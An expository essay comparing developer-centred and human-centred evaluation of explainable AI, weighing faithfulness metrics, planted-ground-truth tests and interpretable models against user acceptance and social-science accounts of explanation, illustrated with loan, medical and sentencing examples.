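# Developer-centred and human-centred evaluation of explainable AI: can user acceptance measure the quality of an explanation?

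## Explanations for developers and explanations for users

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that develops methods for showing people how an AI system reached an output. AI systems score loan applications, read medical scans and estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of them use neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting thousands or billions of numerical weights, and people cannot read the reason for an output directly from those weights. An explanation method therefore produces something small enough for a person to understand, such as a ranked list of factors, a highlighted image or a sentence.

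Researchers have never agreed on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Developer-centred evaluation relies on expert inspection, or on computed tests that compare the explanation with the model's behaviour. Human-centred evaluation examines what the explanation does for the people who receive it, many of whom have no training in AI. Much of this human-centred work measures success by users' approval. The tension between the two approaches goes back to the medical advice programs of the 1970s.

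### A refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, carries credit-card debt and started a new job eight months ago.

A *feature attribution* scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. Suppose the model gave this applicant 0.42 and the average applicant gets 0.60. The attribution divides the shortfall of 0.18 among the facts on the form: −0.12 for income, −0.08 for card debt, −0.03 for the new job and +0.05 for a clean payment record. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also uses a loan example, and describes the scores as measuring how influential each feature was for a particular applicant. When the input is an image, researchers usually draw the scores over it as a heatmap.

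A *counterfactual* names a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the example of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, the applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal and that £45,000 would have led to an offer. To find such a statement they hold the model *f* fixed and search for an altered applicant *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

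λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the real applicant, *y′* is the score the applicant would need, and *d* measures the distance between the real and altered applicants. Raising λ step by step forces the altered applicant's score towards *y′*. The version of *d* that Wachter and colleagues recommend divides each change by the usual spread of that feature in the data and sums the results, which tends to leave most features untouched. The applicant then hears about only one or two changes. Anyone with access to the model can check the statement by running the model again with the new income.

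A *written reason* is a sentence in ordinary language, such as "income too low for the amount requested". In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require creditors to give reasons when they reject an application, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020). A clerk or a second model can write the sentence. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on explanations from human players, put the strategy into words. Lipton points out that such sentences may sound right without describing how the acting model made its choices.

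All three explanations are *post-hoc*, meaning they are produced after the fact and from outside the model. Lipton contrasts them with transparency, where a person can follow the model itself, for instance by working through a short points table by hand. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes how a model functions from how it behaved in a given case. Post-hoc explanations appeal to the bank because it can keep whichever model predicts best and add explanations afterwards. But the explanation is then separate from the model, and someone has to check that the two agree.

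### MYCIN and the expert systems

That gap hardly existed in the early expert systems, which stored their knowledge as rules that human specialists had supplied. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that identified bacterial infections and recommended drugs. Under its rule 9, if an organism is gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

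Explanation in MYCIN began as a tool for its developers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a look back by the MYCIN group, recounts how Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP to help with debugging. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would give a physician a partial justification for the question on the screen, so they wrote a translator.

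Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, described the mature version of MYCIN's explanation system. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY. The program then printed its current goal (finding the category of the organism), the facts it had already established, and the rule it needed the answer to evaluate. Typing WHY again moved up to the next goal, the organism's identity. HOW went in the opposite direction and showed the rules or earlier answers behind an established fact. MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" of its goals and the rules it had tried, recording whether each rule succeeded and, if it failed, why.

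The program printed the rules it was running, so what the physician read was accurate, but it could still be unhelpful. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe describe a rule that pairs the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second drug against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The two drugs reinforce each other, but the rule doesn't mention this because MYCIN could reach the right prescription without it. A novice would therefore have to guess the reason, which a specialist would already know. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, MYCIN could answer a WHY question only in terms of its rules and goals, and it held no justification for its rules.

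Wallis and Shortliffe listed four functions of a good explanation. It lets builders examine the program's reasoning when errors arise, assures users that the reasoning is logical (which increases acceptance), may persuade users that unexpected advice is appropriate, and educates users where their knowledge is weak. An inaccurate explanation may persuade users, but it doesn't help builders find errors. Wallis and Shortliffe did not present this as a conflict, since they also required explanations to represent the program's reasoning adequately, and their prototype varied only the amount of detail. Users rated their expertise on a scale of 1 to 10. When asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program followed the same causal chain for everyone but gave a level-3 user two links and a level-6 user five.

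In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe had 146 physicians rate fifteen possible demands on a consultation program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions scored highest, averaging 1.42, while the demand that a program never make an incorrect diagnosis averaged −0.45. The second item asked for perfection, and Teach and Shortliffe took the answers to mean that a program as good as a human expert would do, so the scores don't show that physicians cared more about explanation than accuracy. The sample was also a friendly one, since 85 of the physicians had registered for a course on medical computing and the other 61 all had ties to Stanford. The physicians did not judge any actual explanations. Teach and Shortliffe still advised designers that a system should justify itself in terms that are "understandable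 and persuasive", two adjectives that describe an effect on the physician.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had twenty practising auditors evaluate an expert system's outputs. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification, an account of why an inference holds, changed attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. In those fields, users are also least likely to notice that a persuasive justification is wrong.

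Some researchers concluded that engineers and users needed different explanations. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, observed that existing explanations suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its end-users, because they were little more than a trace of the problem-solving steps. Tim Miller later made a related complaint about the explanations that machine-learning researchers build. In Wick and Thompson's "reconstructive" approach, a separate process composes the explanation. It starts from the system's reasoning, adds other knowledge of the subject, and may reorganise the steps substantially. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, went further and proposed that the explainer could substitute a more understandable strategy when the system's own is too complicated for a user. To justify this, he compared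 the explainer to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill in the rest from related knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. The comparison helps explain why human explanations read well, but a substituted strategy cannot help an engineer find a fault, and it misleads a user who takes it for a record of what the program did.

### Three levels of evaluation

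MYCIN could explain its conclusions accurately by replaying the rules it had used. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with learned weights, which made accurate explanations harder to produce. Researchers now had many explanation methods but no common way to compare them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticised the usual standard as "you'll know it when you see it" and proposed three levels of evaluation. The loan examples in the table are illustrations.

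| Level | Who takes part | What a test might look like for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Loan officers review refusals with and without explanations, and researchers count the mistaken refusals they catch |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, doing a simplified task | Volunteers choose the better of two explanations, or use one to predict the model's decision |
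| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program computes a score, such as how few features the explanation contains |

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure how well the system serves its purpose. The two researchers suggest comparing the system's explanations with those humans write for the same task. But such tests are slow and expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, reports that researchers in that field rarely run them.

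Human-centred evaluation covers the two levels that involve people. Developer-centred evaluation mostly fits the functionally grounded level, but only loosely. Doshi-Velez and Kim saw functional measures, such as sparsity (using few features), as proxies for how easily a person could understand a model, and they wanted human experiments to validate a measure before anyone relied on it. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* instead uses "functionally grounded" to describe measures of how well an explanation reflects the model. Expert inspection, the other half of developer-centred practice, has no obvious place in the scheme because it involves a person, such as a developer looking over a heatmap, but no defined task.

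The human-grounded level also contains two different kinds of test. In a forced choice, people pick the explanation they find better, which records their approval. In *forward simulation*, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a related task, they must say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants can fail either of these prediction tasks even if they like the explanation. Like application-grounded tests, these tasks measure how well people perform with an explanation, rather than whether they approve of it or how it compares computationally with the model.

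### Faithfulness, plausibility and acceptance

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) list a confusing variety of other names, such as "fidelity" and "descriptive accuracy" for faithfulness and "persuasiveness" for plausibility. They also argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A *faithfulness metric* is a computed score meant to estimate faithfulness without asking people.

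An explanation can be faithful to a model's calculation without being plausible to a reader, or the reverse. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) gives an example of each case. A description of a prediction in terms of vectors with very many dimensions may be exactly right but mean nothing to a reader, while a concise plain-language summary may read well but have no connection with the calculation that produced the prediction.

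*User acceptance* is users' approval of an explanation or of the advice it supports. The term covers at least three things, which studies do not always distinguish. A user may like the explanation, which researchers measure with satisfaction ratings. A user may feel that the explanation has made the system understandable, which researchers measure with self-reports that a forward-simulation test may or may not confirm. Or a user may follow the advice, which researchers can observe without asking for an opinion. The refused applicant might find the bank's letter clear and courteous and still appeal. A loan officer with forty files to clear might follow every recommendation without reading the explanations.

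Ratings of trust are harder to classify because, as Lipton points out, "trust" can mean confidence that a model performs well, a feeling of ease with it, or willingness to hand over control. Following advice is also an ambiguous measure, since it is a good outcome only when the advice is right. Researchers call following wrong advice *overreliance*. If a study reports only how often users agreed with a system, readers cannot tell how much of that agreement was overreliance.

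### Accuracy about the model and accuracy about the world

An explanation can be faithful to a model even when the model's reasoning is bad. Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real in the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If the model had been used to decide who needed urgent care, it would have directed that treatment away from them. An explanation listing asthma as a factor that lowered the predicted risk would describe the model accurately but would be dangerous as medical guidance.

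A physician who saw that explanation would probably rate it poorly, and the rating would be hard to interpret because the explanation correctly reveals a fault in the model. If a designer responded by dropping asthma from the list, the ratings might well rise while the model stayed the same.

Wachter and colleagues write that a counterfactual describes what a system believes, and that those beliefs "need not reflect reality", as when a person trusts someone for being a Capricorn. They also trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce bias against black students. In one run, with race limited to its two recorded values, every counterfactual they list for a black student changed the student's race to white. This is evidence of how the network treated race, but not of any student's ability.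 They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

Feature attributions raise the same problem. One popular family of methods uses Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To apply it, a researcher must decide how to treat features whose values are not yet known. One option treats them as independent of the known ones, so a feature the model never uses scores zero. The other preserves the correlations in the data, so a postcode the model ignores can still receive a score because it tends to go with income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither option is right in general. They compared the two on credit risk and biological discovery and found that a different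 one performed better in each. A biologist may care mainly about patterns in nature, but the refused loan applicant needs an account that is true to the model, because the model's score led to the refusal.

Users can also accept an explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. Wick distinguished explanations of a decision, which cover the steps behind it, from explanations of the world, such as how the heart works. "People on low incomes fall behind on repayments more often" is an explanation of the world. It could be true, and a loan applicant could find it reasonable, even if the bank's model never used income.

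## The case for judging explanations by their accuracy about the model

Under the official interpretation of US credit rules, the reasons a lender gives in a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, connect this requirement to the law's purpose of discouraging discrimination. If any believable reason were enough, a lender could cite something innocuous when the real reason was the applicant's race.

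Engineers also need accurate explanations, because an inaccurate explanation of a faulty prediction can lead them to fix the wrong thing. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) calls faithfulness possibly the most important property to assess, because an unfaithful attribution can make a model seem to rely on sensible features when it relies on noise. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanation methods should have faithfulness built in, and describes plausibility as important but not essential.

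### Why approval cannot stand in for accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge faithfulness at all. People who need an explanation don't know how the model reached its output, so they can compare the explanation only with their own idea of how the task should be done. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility. For the same reason, annotators can't supply correct explanations for researchers to check others against.

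Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue in *RISE* for keeping people out of the evaluation of explanations. In one of their examples, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph "car", and the heatmap highlights the road. Most people would rate that heatmap poorly, but the classifier may well have learned to recognise cars by the roads under them. They also describe a photograph of several sheep in which a widely used classifier detected a cow. Their heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. An annotator asked to outline the cow would find none, but the heatmap shows an engineer which animal the classifier mistook for one.

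Jacovi and Goldberg see the greatest danger when someone acts on the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A judge might question or ignore an explanation that looked absurd, but would have no reason to doubt one that looked right.

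Their guidelines follow from this argument. Researchers should state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility, and use methods suited to the one they chose. A test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation's quality. It should not use correct answers provided by people either, because a method must also be able to explain a model's mistakes. If users perform better with an explanation, that is not evidence that it is faithful, since an explanation that merely looks more sensible when the model is right will help them too. The remaining guideline, on models described as "inherently interpretable", responds to Cynthia Rudin, whose argument comes at the end of this section.

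Other researchers would combine the two qualities. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, assign fidelity, their word for faithfulness, mainly to model developers and "persuasibility" to end-users. They suggest that a weighted sum could give an overall mark. They also warn, citing Bernease Herman, that pursuing satisfaction too far produces explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system. A weighted sum does little to prevent this, because high persuasibility would offset low fidelity and give the judge's convincing but false explanation a middling mark.

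People can sometimes judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. If they know part of what the model relies on, for example because they planted a clue in its training data, they can compare the explanation with what they know. Some of the best tests of faithfulness work this way.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

If researchers rule out opinion, they need other evidence of a model's reasoning, which they cannot observe directly in a readable form. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out for debate without endorsing them.

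The *model assumption* holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If so, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption also justifies testing an explanation that can make its own predictions, such as a short list of rules standing in for a neural network, by counting how often its predictions match the model's. But models can behave identically for different reasons. If every applicant from certain postcodes had a low income and nobody else did, a model using postcode and a model using income could refuse exactly the same people.

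Under the *prediction assumption*, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Two refused applicants who differ only in that one earns £30,000 and the other £30,050 should then receive nearly the same explanation. If their explanations are very different, that is evidence against the explanation method. Evidence in its favour is harder to collect because it requires checking a very large number of pairs. The test is also hard to apply to text, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount.

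The *linearity assumption* holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heatmaps depend on it, and so do tests that erase the highlighted parts and watch the output. It fails whenever features interact. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that responds if either of two inputs is present. When both are, removing the first changes nothing, so the test wrongly classes it as useless. The same error would occur with a bank's model that refused anyone with either heavy card debt or a new job, if an applicant had both.

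### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion are erasure tests for images. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed them alongside RISE, their own method for producing heatmaps. To compute a deletion score, a program:

1. ranks the pixels from most to least important, according to the heatmap;
2. replaces the top-ranked pixels with a constant value, such as flat grey, and runs the model again;
3. repeats this with more and more pixels until none of the original image remains;
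4. plots the probability of the original label against the fraction of pixels removed, and measures the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell sharply when the pixels marked as important were removed. Suppose a model is 0.90 sure that a picture shows a goldfish, and the program removes the pixels a quarter at a time. With a heatmap that correctly marks the pixels the prediction depends on, the probability falls to 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, which gives an area of 0.20. With a less accurate heatmap, it falls to 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0, which gives an area of 0.60.

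In the insertion test, the program instead starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area under the curve is good. Petsiuk and colleagues chose blur over a blank canvas because the shape of a restored patch can mislead the classifier. For instance, an oval patch on a plain background may look like a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods on both tests depends heavily on the choice of filler.

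### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark with two related measures. Write *m*(*x*) for the probability that the model gives its predicted label on input *x*, and *r* for the words the explanation highlights. Then:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on the highlighted words. The sufficiency score is confusingly named, because a *low* score is good. It means the highlighted words were almost enough by themselves.

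Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.80 probability of being negative, and an explanation highlights two words, the director's surname and "sequel". Without them the model gives 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45. With only those two words it gives 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08. Both scores suggest the model relied on the two words, perhaps because this director's sequels got bad reviews in the training data.

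Suppose a second explanation of the same prediction highlights "tedious" and "wooden". Readers prefer it because those words are why a person would call the review negative. But removing them only lowers the probability to 0.78, and keeping only those words gives 0.41.

| Highlighted words | Output without them | Output with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Readers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
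| Director's surname, "sequel" | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.08 | Lower |
| "Tedious", "wooden" | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.39 | Higher |

A developer who chose explanations by readers' preference would pick the second explanation and never learn that the model was giving reviews lower scores because of a director's name.

DeYoung and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast in real film reviews. They compared two ways of scoring words. One used the model's attention weights, internal numbers that set how heavily each word counts at one stage of the calculation. The other used LIME, which repeatedly alters the input, records the outputs and fits a simple model to them. They averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words by each score. They also measured how well each ranking matched the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, on a scale where 1 is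 a perfect match.

| Ranking of words in film reviews | Match with human-marked evidence | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's words matched the human evidence barely better than a random ordering did, yet removing them changed the model's output most. However, LIME scored best on both measures on two of the seven datasets, one about checking factual claims and the other about whether one sentence follows from another. LIME may also have an advantage in this comparison, because it chooses words by altering the input and comprehensiveness also scores them by altering the input. The annotators marked evidence for the correct answer without rating any explanations, so the first column is only an indirect measure of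 what users would approve.

### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Tests based on rankings ignore the exact scores in a feature attribution. One check is whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an applicant and its output for a reference case. The refused applicant's attribution passes, since its four scores sum to the whole shortfall. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to make the scores add up pass this check trivially. Swapping the scores for income and card debt would leave the total unchanged, so the attribution would still pass.

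*Faithfulness correlation*, one of eight metrics that Shanklin and colleagues compare, is more demanding. A program picks many random groups of features and replaces each group with neutral values. It then measures how closely the resulting changes in output correlate with the sum of the attributions in each group. Swapping the attributions of income and card debt would usually lower this score, because replacing income alone would then change the output by more than its attribution indicated.

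Shanklin and colleagues also show that faithfulness metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, which they attribute to an ambiguity in the explanations. Highlighting two words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough for the prediction. Comprehensiveness tests the first reading, and sufficiency tests the second.

### Planting the right answer

All of these metrics infer the model's reasoning from how its outputs change when its inputs are altered. Another approach is to design the experiment so that researchers know in advance what information the model must be using.

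Zhou and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose cancer images all carry a small timestamp. A model could learn to rely on the timestamp and ignore the tumour, and an explanation should reveal this. To test whether explanations do, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels on photographs of easily confused bird species, so that nothing about the birds could predict the labels. They then altered every image with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A model that scored well on new images must have learned to detect the alteration.

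The correct explanation was now known, and the researchers measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region:

share = (sum of |*s*| inside the region) ÷ (sum of |*s*| over the whole image)

where *s* is the score of each pixel. The ideal is close to 100 per cent. They counted the same region in images *without* the alteration, because a model may legitimately rely on its absence. For explanations that select features without scoring them, they used precision (how many of the selected features were correct) and recall (how many of the correct features were selected), since an explanation could otherwise get full marks by selecting everything.

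The researchers examined the 70 of 100 models that reached more than 95 per cent accuracy. None of the five heatmap methods consistently came close to the ideal. The best was SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, which on average placed 69 per cent of its attribution in regions covering 40 per cent of the image. A random heatmap would have placed about 40 per cent there. This is strong evidence against relying on such heatmaps unchecked, because a radiologist looking for an unknown artefact would have less information than the researchers did.

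Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes. A model answers a question about one shape, such as its colour. The program that wrote the question records which shape it concerns, so the researchers can calculate how much of the explanation's heatmap lies on that shape. They avoided real photographs with hand-drawn outlines because a classifier may rely on the background, as when classifiers detected a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) handles the background differently. It places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures and uses the same mix of pictures for every kind.

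Planted answers are consistent with Jacovi and Goldberg's ban on human-provided correct answers, because they record what the model had to use rather than what people think it should use. The evidence is strongest in Zhou and colleagues' design, where the model could not reach high accuracy any other way. In the artificial scenes, researchers still have to assume that a model which answers correctly used the right shape. A method that passes on doctored images may still fail on a bank's model, where nobody planted the clues the model uses.

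### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had mostly used such tests to classify explanations as either faithful or unfaithful, and usually found them unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation is an approximation that leaves information out, so a determined researcher will always find some input where it departs from the model. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want criteria for when a method is faithful *enough* to be useful.

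They suggest grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might work well for film reviews but poorly for answering questions, or by region of the input. For example, an explanation method for the loan model might be reliable for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed, and the bank could then use it only for the first group. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) expressed the proposal mathematically. Researchers choose how to measure the explanation's similarity to the model's internal states, which interventions on the model to test, and how to combine the results into one score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

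Grading makes the standard more practical, but the grade alone doesn't show whether an explanation is accurate enough. Someone has to decide that by looking at how people will use the explanation. For example, whether a comprehensiveness score of 0.45 is enough depends on whether the explanation is for debugging a film-review classifier or for a court.

### Models that need no separate explanation

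In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) accepts that accuracy comes first and concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models altogether for such decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and since users can't tell which ones, they can't trust the explanation or the model behind it.

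Rudin adds that even near-perfect agreement with a model's predictions does not make an explanation accurate, and this undermines the model assumption. COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of a system that does not. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could therefore fit the predictions well but misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them.

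Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. An algorithm called CORELS produced one from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

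(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. The three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. According to Rudin, at a typing error rate of 1 per cent, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires would contain at least one mistake.

The comparison shows that some opaque systems are unnecessary, but it is less convincing as proof that all separate explanations must mislead. Rudin's argument is about explanations that imitate the whole model, whereas a counterfactual is a claim about one applicant that the bank can check exactly. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for other reasons, for instance that the smallest change to an application may not be the same for everyone. Rudin also concedes that interpretable models take more effort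 and expertise to build, and that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Researchers once described attention weights this way because they are part of the model's own calculation, but later work cast doubt on whether they show which words mattered. A list of three rules passes the test easily, since anyone can follow it by hand. Rizzo and colleagues likewise have no doubt that a linear model's weights are faithful, provided the features are on a common scale, but add that such a model can be almost a black box to a non-expert.

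The question is harder for large models that developers advertise as interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. It splits each output score into contributions from concepts that people can name, plus a remainder. Its average benchmark performance came within about 10 per cent of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so interpretability reduced performance only modestly.

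Madsen and colleagues also give conditions that others can check. The attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change when someone alters a concept or removes a word. The alteration must be of a kind included in the model's training, so that the change in output is meaningful. Both conditions concern the numbers, and for concepts the design makes the arithmetic exact. The concepts' names need a separate check. In the researchers' example, a variable labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender, so the label could mislead a reader even if every numerical prediction about the variable were correct.

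## The case for judging explanations by the people who receive them

Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a feature attribution in which every score is correct. A developer could use the scores to check the model, but the applicant can't tell from them whether paying off the card would be enough to get the loan, or whether the bank made a mistake that would justify an appeal.

Supporters of human-centred evaluation would say that this explanation has failed, however faithful it is. The psychologist Denis Hilton wrote that in any explanation "someone explains something to someone", and a faithfulness metric leaves out the recipient. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), producing an explanation is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because the explanation must also be relevant to its recipients and make sense to them. Researchers can only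 check this by testing the explanation on people.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), users could not understand technical explanations even when these were algorithmically correct, and asked for concrete examples linked to "the care context". Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, point out that an explanation can also be stable but uninformative. Their tool displays a model's rules beside three sets of feature attributions. When three specialists tried it, the one with no background in explainable AI had more trouble connecting the rules to the attributions. Three people are too few to establish much, but no faithfulness metric could have detected this problem.

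Jacovi and Goldberg could accept all of this, because their argument that users cannot judge faithfulness is compatible with caring whether users understand. The disagreement is over how much users' approval can establish.

### Explanations that researchers build for themselves

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to decide what counts as a good explanation for everyone else. They borrow the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" from the programmer Alan Cooper, who complained that software is hard to use because programmers design it for people like themselves.

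As a rough check, the critics went through the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and judged 17 of the papers to be on topic. Four of these had evaluated their methods with data from human studies, and only one had derived its method from social-science research on explanation. Researchers in the field had suggested the papers, so the critics had not chosen weak papers to criticise, but the sample was very small and they called it only illustrative.

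Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) did a much larger count in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers excluded 16 of these as off topic and found that 128 of the rest, or 0.7 per cent of the original total, included some form of human study.

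The true share is probably higher, because the first filter would have excluded any paper that described its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent. However, they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included an evaluation with users. Some papers in the larger total may have been written for developers, with no claim that a layperson would understand the result. Still, by any of these figures, most explanation methods are published without being tested on people.

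The studies that did involve people were often weak. Many asked participants whether they found the method explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Miller and colleagues had asked for more, since they wanted researchers to start from what psychologists already know about explanation. They did not demand an experiment in every paper and accepted computed proxies for early-stage methods.

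### How people explain things to each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people's everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social.

*Contrastive* means that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. His example is a program that identifies spiders, beetles, bees and flies in pictures. If a user asks why it labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, "eight legs" is a good answer, because beetles have six. If the user asks why another picture is a fly and not a beetle, "six legs" is true but doesn't help, because both have six. A better answer is that the fly has five eyes and the beetle has two, in Miller's simplified scheme.

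The refused applicant might likewise ask why the bank turned them down but lent to a colleague on the same salary. Income has the largest score in the attribution, but it cannot explain a difference between two people who earn the same, whereas card debt might. A correct ranking of factors can therefore put first a factor that doesn't answer the applicant's question. Computer programs rarely have information about which question the user is asking. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that some methods take the nearest alternative category as the foil, and argues that the foil should represent the user's own reasoning.

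Explanations are *selective* because people pick one or two causes out of many. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but people cite the faulty seals because oxygen is present at every launch. However, people do not always like explanations that leave causes out. In a study of song recommendations that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave participants the most accurate picture of how the recommender worked, but required more effort. Participants least liked explanations that were correct but incomplete, and they asked for more clarification when given them.

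Finally, explanations are *social*, in that people fit them to what the listener already knows, whereas a heatmap is the same for everyone who looks at it. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They chose causes they believed the partner did not know about, so their explanations differed depending on whether the partner had already heard about George or about the fight.

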